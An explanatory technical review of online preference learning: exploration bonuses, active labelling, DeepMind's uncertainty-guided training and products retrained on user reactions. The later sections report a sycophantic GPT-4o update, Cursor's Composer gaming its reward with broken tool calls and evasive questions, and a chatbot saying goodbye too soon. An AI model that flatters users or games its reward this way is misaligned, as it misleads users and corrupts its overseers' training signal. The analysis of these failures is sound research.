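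### XPO with a language model

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They ran three rounds with large batches of prompts, used a preference model as the judge, and compared XPO with iterative DPO under the same setup. After the third round, XPO had a length-adjusted score of 29.35% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.33% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, XPO scored 27.2% and DPO scored 24.9%. XPO had been slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round.

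These gains are smaller than the 3 to 4 percentage points of variation between training runs that Xie and colleagues report. XPO also scored 75.97% on the mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 72.93% for DPO and 73.46% for the model before preference training. Their claim that XPO needs less data rests mainly on a comparison with another team's model, which had learned from the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt. XPO used two answers per prompt and scored higher on Arena-Hard (27.2% versus 23.1%) but lower on AlpacaEval (29.35% versus 31.7%).

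### How each bonus identifies unfamiliar answers

Two other teams published similar bonuses shortly before XPO. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) adds the estimated value of the best policy to the objective for fitting rewards, so it favours optimistic rewards among those that fit the comparisons about equally well. Self-exploring language models (SELM) biases the fit towards answers that might have high rewards. Xie and colleagues report that both methods improved results in experiments, but note that SELM has no guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs, and that VPO's guarantee covers only linear models and depends exponentially on the strength of the KL penalty.

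XPO treats an answer as unfamiliar if the comparisons so far allow its implied reward to be high, and has no separate measure of unfamiliarity. It recalculates this in every round from all the comparisons, so this part follows the changing policy. But the answers that the bonus makes less likely always come from the original policy, even after the current policy has stopped producing anything like them. Xie and colleagues say that the guarantee also holds for some other choices, such as drawing these answers from a mixture of all the policies so far. That would keep them closer to what the current policy produces.

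Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that earlier bonuses do not track how well past comparisons cover a particular answer. A policy may therefore abandon a promising kind of answer after a few bad results. Their method, DEPO, uses the linear uncertainty formula described in the previous section:

b = γ√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

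Here ψ is the difference between the features of two answers, V records the pairs the judge has already compared, and γ sets the scale. The features come from the original model's last layer, averaged over the answer's words and compressed to 512 numbers.

V grows with every comparison, so DEPO's record of what the judge has seen stays current. The features come from a frozen model, which avoids the mismatch between old records and new features discussed in the previous section. But if the frozen model represents two kinds of answer the same way, DEPO treats the second as familiar once the judge has seen enough of the first, even if the current policy has learned to distinguish them.

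The practical version also differs from the theory. It adds

α × Σ σ(β ln[π(y′)/π₀(y′)] + b)

to the objective that training maximises, where each y′ is the second answer in a past pair. The sum covers only answers that the judge has already seen, so it can stop the policy from abandoning them too soon but does not directly favour an answer that has never appeared. XPO's term instead takes probability away from the original policy's answers, and some of it can go to an answer that nobody has seen.

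The uncertainty b probably has little effect in this version. It does not depend on the policy during an update, so it changes only the slope of σ, and therefore the size of the term's gradient. Zhang and colleagues set γ so that b is about 0.02 for a typical past pair, which can change the size of the gradient by at most about 2%. Much of the method's advantage may come from another part of it.

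The advantage is fairly consistent. The table shows results after three rounds for plain DPO, XPO, DEPO and POPO, an earlier method whose bonus depends on the predicted chance of winning a comparison.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on prompts like those in training | GSM8K | Medium coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 15.2% |
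| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 77.6% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 78.4% | 18.8% |

The bonus helps only if its strength, α, is set well. When Zhang and colleagues doubled α, DEPO's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, scored by the judge used in training, fell from 92.8% to 89.6%, below plain DPO's 91.2%. With α at a tenth of its usual value, the win rate was 90.2%, also below plain DPO's. But a bonus that weak should behave almost like no bonus, so differences of about a point between single settings may not mean much.

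Zhang and colleagues also tested which policies should supply the two answers in each pair. After three rounds, average reward was 0.21 when both answers came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original policy. They suggest that the original policy becomes so easy to beat that comparisons with it teach the model little. The result conflicts with XPO's theoretical reason for including the original policy's answers, but the test used DEPO and changed the source of both answers at once.

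### Choosing among answers already written

Exploration bonuses change what the policy produces, whereas *active selection* leaves the policy's objective alone and chooses which of the available answers a judge should compare. It therefore cannot find an answer that has not been generated. If a policy generates eight answers to each prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.0001 will appear for fewer than one prompt in 1,000. But generating answers is usually much cheaper than having people judge them, so a team could generate 30,000 answers and pay for labels on only the most informative few.

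Active preference optimization (APO), a method from Das and colleagues, selects the pair whose reward difference has the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels when the aim is to predict the winner of every pair. Suppose the estimated difference is 1.5 ± 1.0 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. APO would select the first pair, although its interval lies entirely above zero and the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead select the pair with the most *remaining uncertainty*:

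half-width of the interval − size of the estimated difference

This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so their rule selects the second.

They calculate the saving for d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small true difference of ε and the others have a difference of 1. A rule that uses only the width of the intervals labels all the pairs about equally often and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels for 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1.

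Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's stored human comparisons, using features from a frozen language model and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, its predictions were more accurate than those of five other rules, including APO and random selection. When the resulting reward models chose the best of eight new answers, the results again favoured the rule, but some confidence intervals included zero.

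They also tested a related method on an artificial set of 60 easy and 40 difficult pairs. One alternative, which always chose the pair with the smallest estimated difference, did much worse than the others. It used most of its labels on the difficult pairs, which had similar features, and learned little about the rest. The pool of pairs stayed the same, so labels can become concentrated even without a changing policy.

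The rule in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) picks an answer that looks good, then scores possible rivals on both quality and uncertainty. On a mathematical test function, weighting the two equally required the fewest comparisons.

### Close calls or clear differences

The most informative pair of answers for predicting preferences may not be the most useful for training a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 60,000 prompts, each answered by 30 open-weight models. An ensemble of small networks estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two answers. A large language model then judged the pair, and the ensemble learned from the result before the next batch.

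The team used each finished dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO model's gain is an average over four tests, and the reward model's gain is on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain of the reward model |
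|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large and a small model from one family (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

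Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better DPO model than training on 60,000 random ones. Rules from the duelling-bandit literature did worse than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues explain that these rules found strong answers but often paired two of them, which left the model little difference to learn from.

Zhao and Jun instead favour close calls, but they measured something different. They count an error on a close pair as heavily as an error on a clear one. For a policy, confusing two almost equally good answers does little harm, while a clear difference shows how the policy should change. The InfoMax row supports this explanation, since its comparisons helped the reward model about as much as random ones did but were worse for DPO. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

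The advantage of clear differences also depends on the training method and the test. DeltaQwen, which uses no judgements and assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one, produced the best DPO model. It did much worse with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. Random selection did very well with those methods but needed a large dataset. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection in the table comes from one test, AlpacaEval.

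Melikidze and colleagues also had to generate 30 answers per prompt, and for their experiments they had the judge score all of them in advance. The rules therefore save money only when judgements cost much more than computation. Using different models may help with the rare-answer problem, because one model may often write an answer that another almost never writes. But the 30 models never changed, so the study does not show whether the same rules would work on answers from a policy in training. Google DeepMind's test of uncertainty-guided labelling, described in the next section, is closer to that situation.

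### Objections to exploration bonuses

A bonus for unfamiliar answers could reward nonsense, since most unfamiliar text is not a good answer. In XPO, the probability taken from ordinary answers can go to odd text as easily as to a new solution, and there is no evidence against either until a judge sees them. But the judge would soon see the odd text and prefer an answer from the original policy. The DPO loss would then make the odd text less likely, and developers would keep the policy that did best in validation. This works well if the model generalises from a few rejected examples to similar text. If it has to learn to avoid each kind of nonsense separately, many labels will go to obviously bad answers.

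The results so far are somewhat reassuring. Xie and colleagues found no significant decline on any benchmark, and DEPO improved coding, where nonsense would fail the tests. But doubling DEPO's bonus caused harm, so the size of the bonus matters, and a team may need extra labels to find a safe one.

The theory also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of its objective. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that XPO's extra term makes the objective non-convex, so training can settle somewhere other than the minimum. They expect the problem to get harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. In the example with answers A and B, exact minimisation switches to B after one round. Training by small steps would raise B's score in proportion to its current probability of only 0.0001, so the policy would barely move. A language model's answers share parameters, so a rare answer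 may rise along with similar ones, but the theorem does not cover this.

Xie and colleagues reply that earlier optimistic methods were impossible to run on large models, while XPO takes a one-line change to existing code. That makes XPO worth testing, but a team that uses it has to rely on the test results rather than the guarantee.

Those results are modest. A difference of about two points on AlpacaEval, as in the original XPO experiment, could easily be chance. The best evidence against this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran both methods again with a different judge and found a similar difference of 2.1 points, with a reported variation of less than 0.7 points for each method. But in their other tests XPO's advantage was about a point or less, and on MT-Bench it scored slightly below DPO.

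The experiments with XPO, DEPO and ActiveUltraFeedback also used no new human judgements. Reward models and language models acted as judges, except in DEPO's coding test, where programs passed or failed. AI judges are cheap enough to make repeating an experiment practical, but a bonus leads the policy towards unfamiliar answers, which a trained judge is most likely to get wrong. If the judge overrates a strange answer, exploration helps the policy find and repeat it. Human reviewers might catch the error, so experiments with AI judges could overstate or understate what a bonus would achieve with people.

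## Google DeepMind's test of uncertainty-guided labelling

Most of the experiments in the previous section gathered comparisons in a few large rounds. In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported a test in which it updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels and used a measure of uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000.

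The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. The team had about 200,000 training prompts and simulated reviewers with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human comparisons. They measured success by the win rate, which is how often the simulator preferred the trained policy's answers to those the policy gave before preference training.

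### Four procedures

| Procedure | When the models change | Which answers the simulator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in | Answers from the original policy |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches | Answers from the latest round's policy |
| Continuous | After every batch | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current policy |
| Continuous with uncertainty | After every batch | The most uncertain pair among 16 by the current policy |

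With 64 labels per batch, the periodic procedure first changes the policy after 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels, it is still collecting comparisons of the original policy's answers, while the continuous procedures have updated the policy more than 300 times.

### A reward model with 100 variants

The best-performing procedure uses an *epistemic neural network*, a model that takes an extra input and can give a different prediction for each value of that input. The spread of these predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

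In DeepMind's version, one large network turns a prompt and an answer into features, and small networks turn the features into scores. One small network gives the point estimate, the score used to train the policy. Another 200 form 100 pairs. In each pair, one network keeps its random initial parameters while the other learns from the labels. Adding their outputs gives a variant of the reward model.

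The fixed networks keep the variants from becoming too similar. In a simplified example, if the right score for a familiar kind of answer is 0.3 and two fixed networks output 0.8 and −0.5, their partners learn to output −0.5 and 0.8, so both sums are 0.3. For an unfamiliar answer, the fixed networks might output 0.6 and −0.7. If the partners have learned nothing about such answers and output roughly zero, the two scores remain about 1.3 points apart.

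Pan and colleagues object that ensembles require too much computation for online training of large language models. DeepMind avoids most of this computation by running the large network once per answer and sharing its features among all the variants. The extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's 9 billion parameters.

But sharing features also limits how the variants can disagree. If the large network represents a sound argument and a plausible but faulty one in the same way, each of the 100 variants will score them equally. The fixed networks add variety only where the features differ, so this design still allows the kind of shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models with common pretraining.

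### Choosing one pair out of 120

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. For each pair, the algorithm uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each variant's two scores into a predicted chance that the first answer wins. It then calculates the variance of the 100 predictions, which is their average squared distance from their mean, and sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulator. The team calls this *information-directed exploration*.

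In an invented example, four variants score three answers, A, B and C. All four put A three points above B, but C ranges from two points below A to two points above it.

| Pair | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| A beats C | 88% | 73% | 27% | 12% | 0.099 |
| B beats C | 27% | 12% | 2% | 1% | 0.011 |

The algorithm sends A and C. C's score varies just as much across the variants in the last row, but they all predict that C will beat B, so that comparison would probably add little information. The rule also skips pairs that every variant scores as a tie, because their variance is zero too.

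The team's examples show the same behaviour. In one, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", so choosing between them gives the reward model information about which reading is right.

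Unlike XPO's bonus, the rule does nothing to bring out a kind of answer that is missing from the 16.

### One batch at a time

Each cycle works roughly as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The algorithm picks the most uncertain pair for each prompt, and the simulator chooses the better answer.
3. The point estimate learns from the 64 choices, and so do the 100 trainable partners.
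4. The policy trains on the judged pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores. Each pair counts once in each order.
5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts. It trains on the highest and lowest of these, and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

In step 5, the reward model supplies the scores instead of the simulator, so 64 labels support 512 training signals for the policy, or eight per label. This may help explain why the best policy the team could train without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the continuous procedure.

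Updating after every batch limits all three kinds of staleness described earlier. The answers come from the current policy, so the algorithm does not request labels for kinds of answers the policy no longer produces. The variants score those answers using the current features. Each batch contains only one pair per prompt, so it is less likely to contain many near-copies.

The variants still become somewhat stale, because updating the point estimate also changes the large network and the features they all use. The trainable partners then adjust to the new features using the latest 64 choices. What they learned from much older labels may no longer fit, especially for kinds of answer that have since become rare. If the policy started writing such answers again, the variants could be confident for reasons that no longer hold.

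### Preventing a collapse

Earlier online methods had a more basic problem. The policy's win rate fell sharply after some number of batches. Developers could go back to a saved policy from before the fall, or delay the fall with smaller training steps, but the team found that both remedies led to worse results than its own method.

Their remedy changes the signal that tells the policy how strongly to favour an answer. For an answer y compared with y′, the signal is

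P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number that the team calls an "affirmative nudge". The update also includes a KL penalty. Suppose the reward model gives y a 70% chance of winning. Without ε, y receives 0.20 and y′ receives −0.20. If ε is 0.02, an invented value, they receive 0.22 and −0.18.

The constant can affect training because the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers are not a random sample, and real steps are not tiny. With a random sample and tiny steps, it would have no effect on average, because all the probabilities must add up to 1 and the upward pushes would cancel. Pushing an answer down frees probability that can go to text the policy has never tried, including nonsense. The constant plausibly helps because it weakens those downward pushes and slightly favours text the policy already writes.

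The collapse resembles overoptimization. But the reward model in these runs kept receiving labels on the policy's latest answers, so outdated scores are less likely to be the whole cause.

### What produced the tenfold saving

The saving of more than 10 to 1 compares the complete procedure with offline training, so it combines the effects of several changes. Plain continuous updating did much better than offline training because it compared fresh answers and updated often. It also needed the nudge, without which the policy would eventually have collapsed.

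Adding uncertainty-guided queries brought another large improvement. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the experiment, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, neither periodic nor plain continuous training matched the full method. The choice of comparisons therefore seems to matter even when the estimates are up to date.

But the full method also had a different reward model. In the other procedures, a single linear layer turned the features into a score, while the point estimate in the epistemic network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. This more flexible model might have learned more from the same labels. A run with the new reward model and randomly chosen pairs would separate its effect from that of using uncertainty to choose pairs.

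### The 2024 study with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, is a cleaner test of query choice because it kept the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate answers to each prompt, and an exploration rule picked two for a simulator to compare. A reward model was trained on these comparisons, 32 at a time. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 new answers to each of 2,048 test prompts, and the simulator compared those picks with ordinary Gemini Nano answers.

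They compared four rules:

- *Passive exploration* took two answers at random.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favoured answers with high scores and ignored uncertainty.
- *Infomax* took the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference, as the 2026 experiment did.
- *Double Thompson sampling* drew one of ten small reward networks at random and took its favourite answer, then drew again until it had a different favourite.

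Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 labels to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Both methods updated the reward model after every batch and used the same fixed language model, so continuous updating cannot explain the difference.

Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about answers that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. In the invented case above, the four variants might disagree widely about two bad answers, and infomax would select that comparison even though neither could be the best answer.

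The 2026 experiment nevertheless succeeded with the infomax rule, possibly because the policy kept learning. As the policy stops writing poor answers, they disappear from the 16 candidates, and the rule wastes fewer labels on them. The fixed model used in 2024 kept producing the same poor answers. If this explanation is right, training on the labels made the simpler rule more useful, but only a direct comparison of the two rules with a changing policy could confirm it.

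### The projection to a million labels

The team also projected that their method would match offline training on a billion labels after only a million, a 1,000-fold gain. No run tested this. They fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended both curves.

Setting the two win rates equal shows that the projected gain grows as n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where n is the number of labels and b₁ and b₂ are the fitted exponents for the uncertainty-guided method and offline training. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, b₁ must be about 2.18 times b₂. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. A modest error in either exponent would therefore change the headline figure of 1,000 several-fold.

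The projection also extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used in the main comparison, and its formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In 2024, the win rates of all four methods appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to their reward models' limited capacity. The 2026 reward model could learn much more because its large network was also trained, but it might still reach a limit well before a billion labels.

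### One simulator for labels and results

The same simulator supplied the labels and determined the win rates. If the simulator slightly overrates confident answers, a method that learns its preferences faster would also learn this bias faster, and the method's win rate could rise without its answers improving. The team gives one encouraging example, a multiple-choice problem about walking speeds that the uncertainty-guided policy solved and the offline policy got wrong, but a single chosen example shows little about the quality of the average answer.

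A high win rate can be misleading. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained several small models with online DPO and tested them on seven standard benchmarks. When a weak reward model was the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points. DeepMind's simulator was much stronger than that reward model, but judging the final policies with people or an unrelated model would be a better test.

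The simulator's preferences also never change, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, and the prompts come from a fixed collection. DeepMind's test therefore involves covariate shift but no concept shift or exogenous drift. If reviewers' standards changed, the 100 variants could all predict the same outdated preference, and nothing would prompt the algorithm to request comparisons that might reveal the change.

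People would also take much longer to respond. About 20,000 labels make 313 batches. If reviewers took an hour per batch, the labelling would take 13 days of round-the-clock work, and at a day per batch it would take more than ten months. A company could let training continue while it waited, but the labels would then describe an older policy. The Weekly Salt finds the evidence for better data efficiency in the simulator solid, but doubts that the projected gains would necessarily carry over to real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

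### Results from related methods

Tests by other teams have produced mixed results. Oh and colleagues found that active selection gave little or no advantage over random pairs, while each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They first picked the prompts for which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Neither criterion measures what a reward model has yet to learn, so the result is only weak evidence against DeepMind's rule. However, training a 2-billion-parameter model on random pairs sometimes ruined its general abilities, and active selection prevented this.

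Melikidze and colleagues came closer to DeepMind's method, because their InfoMax rule also used an epistemic neural network. For DPO, the comparisons InfoMax chose did worse than random ones. For training a reward model, they did better by 1.9 percentage points, just below the 2 points that the team treats as significant.

The two teams' results may conflict partly because they used the pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on the uncertain pairs that the rule selected, in which both answers may be almost equally good. DeepMind used the selected pairs mainly to improve the reward model, then used that model to find clearer contrasts for the policy. Three-quarters of the policy's training signals came from pairs chosen for their scores. This difference does not explain why InfoMax barely helped the reward model in Melikidze and colleagues' study.

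DeepMind's algorithm also requests one comparison for every prompt in a batch, even if the variants agree on all 120 pairs. The team lists the selection of prompts as future work. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tried this with a related method. Each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best of 20 answers, and the algorithm calculates the entropy of the votes:

−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j. With ten reward models, a unanimous vote gives 0 and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. Prompts with high entropy go to the judge. For the rest, the ensemble supplies the label itself, which trains the policy but not the reward models.

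On two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, AERO had higher win rates than three other online methods given the same number of judgements. On one of the models, it only slightly outperformed the closest of the three, the method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which also combines Thompson sampling with reward-model uncertainty. Singhal and colleagues did not run DeepMind's algorithm, so their result supports the general approach but does not replicate the tenfold saving.

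AERO also makes shared errors harder to catch. In DeepMind's plain continuous procedure, each of the 16 answers has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching the judge. Under AERO, if all the reward models vote for the same bad answer, the prompt never reaches the judge, and the policy may train on the ensemble's mistaken label.

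## Assistants retrained on their users' reactions

In DeepMind's test, a simulator with fixed preferences supplied every label. Companies with a product in use can instead collect labels from their customers, who click a thumbs-up button, send a heart or accept a suggested line of code. These labels cost almost nothing and arrive in large numbers. But users choose when to respond, and each model update changes what they see next. It can also change who keeps using the product, what they ask for and which answers they rate.

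### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

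OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, which cover matters such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. None of the checks before launch stopped it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
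| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process |

OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well, despite the testers' doubts. But its A/B tests also measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' taste for flattery could distort both training and testing, much as a bias in DeepMind's simulator could.

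The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. A shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, the company said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

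### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI established that the update included the new rating signal, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and that its checks missed the problem. It was less sure of the cause, but its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause it. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

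This explanation is plausible. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.10, and three new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.04. Adding any one of them leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.06, but adding all three puts it behind by 0.02, so training pushes the policy towards flattery. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this.

OpenAI could have tested whether user ratings caused the sycophancy by training the same update without them, but neither of its accounts reports such an experiment. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a company can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it. It also shows only the first round of a feedback loop, since ratings of earlier versions changed the model but there was little time to train another model on ratings of the flattering one.

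### Code suggestions that users accept or reject

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a feedback loop that repeats many more times. It explains how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on users' choices. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day.

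Jain illustrates the reward with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and jumps to other places in the code.

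Training uses the *policy gradient*, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the average reward fastest:

gradient = average of [reward × gradient of ln π(a | s)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code and a is the action the policy takes in that state. The formula is correct only if the actions come from the policy being trained, so after each update Cursor must release the new version to users and collect fresh reactions. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive at the stated volume.

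Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of coding, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790, of which users would accept about 303 and reject 487 instead of 700. The main gain was therefore fewer interruptions. Jain does not report whether Cursor compared the two models on randomly assigned users.

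### Cases that the model stops labelling

When Tab shows no suggestion, the user has nothing to accept or reject. So if training leads the model to stop suggesting some kind of edit, it also stops the collection of labels on that kind of edit, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The policy gradient makes recovery slow. Suppose the policy shows suggestions for one kind of edit with probability π, so its average reward there is π(p − 0.25). If training adjusts the log-odds of showing a suggestion, the slope of the reward is

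π(1 − π)(p − 0.25)

Suppose users would accept 40% of these suggestions. The slope is 0.0375 if the policy shows them half the time, but about 0.0015 if it shows them 1% of the time. Over 10,000 opportunities, the first policy would collect 5,000 labels and the second 100.

A policy that suggests too often quickly collects rejections, and retraining on them corrects the mistake. Suggesting too rarely is harder to detect, because the acceptance rate counts only suggestions that users saw. What the model learns from similar edits may help, but retraining still biases the policy towards making too few suggestions.

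One remedy is to show a small random share of the suggestions the model would normally withhold. If users accept 10% of them, each one shown lowers the reward by an average of 0.15, and showing 10,000 would give an estimate of their acceptance rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Cursor could also compare withheld suggestions with what people typed next, although programmers sometimes accept code they would not have written themselves.

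### A coding agent retrained every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can collect reactions, update the model, test it and release a new version in about five hours. This short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. They warn that training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

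In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Composer works by issuing commands called tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. A genuine attempt at a hard task might fail and earn a negative reward, while a broken call had no effect on training. Composer therefore began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

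The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward. In both cases, as with Tab's silence, the model could avoid a bad label by not taking the action that users would judge.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is reasonable for failures that users notice, such as an agent that stops editing, but less convincing for flattery, which users may enjoy. It is also less convincing for code whose defects appear weeks later, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

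### Who gives feedback

Users who rate answers are not a random sample, and neither are the answers they rate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users attach to only about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing.

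Uses that make up a small share of messages can supply most of the positive labels. Suppose 10% of messages are companionship chats and 0.55% of those receive a heart, compared with 0.05% of other messages. The overall rate is then 0.1%, but companionship chats receive 55% of the hearts. Han and colleagues also treated the lack of a heart as a negative label, so if a programmer never sends hearts, even the good answers they receive are counted as bad.

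Some of this bias cancels out. Han and colleagues' training picked the best of four answers to the same prompt, and a user's general reluctance to send hearts lowers the scores of all four equally. But the reward model learned what makes one answer more pleasing than another mostly from emotional chats, and it may apply those lessons to other kinds of chat.

They compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts during training:

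| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts made farewells more common, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

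In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to analyse more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to adopt false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. These received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

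Users gave lower ratings when they had delegated a decision or judgement and showed signs of regret. They gave above-average ratings when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, probably because they did not realise it was false. This kind of harm therefore seems to lower ratings mainly when the user recognises it.

A reward model does not necessarily inherit all the bias in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, using it to choose among up to 32 answers did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers.

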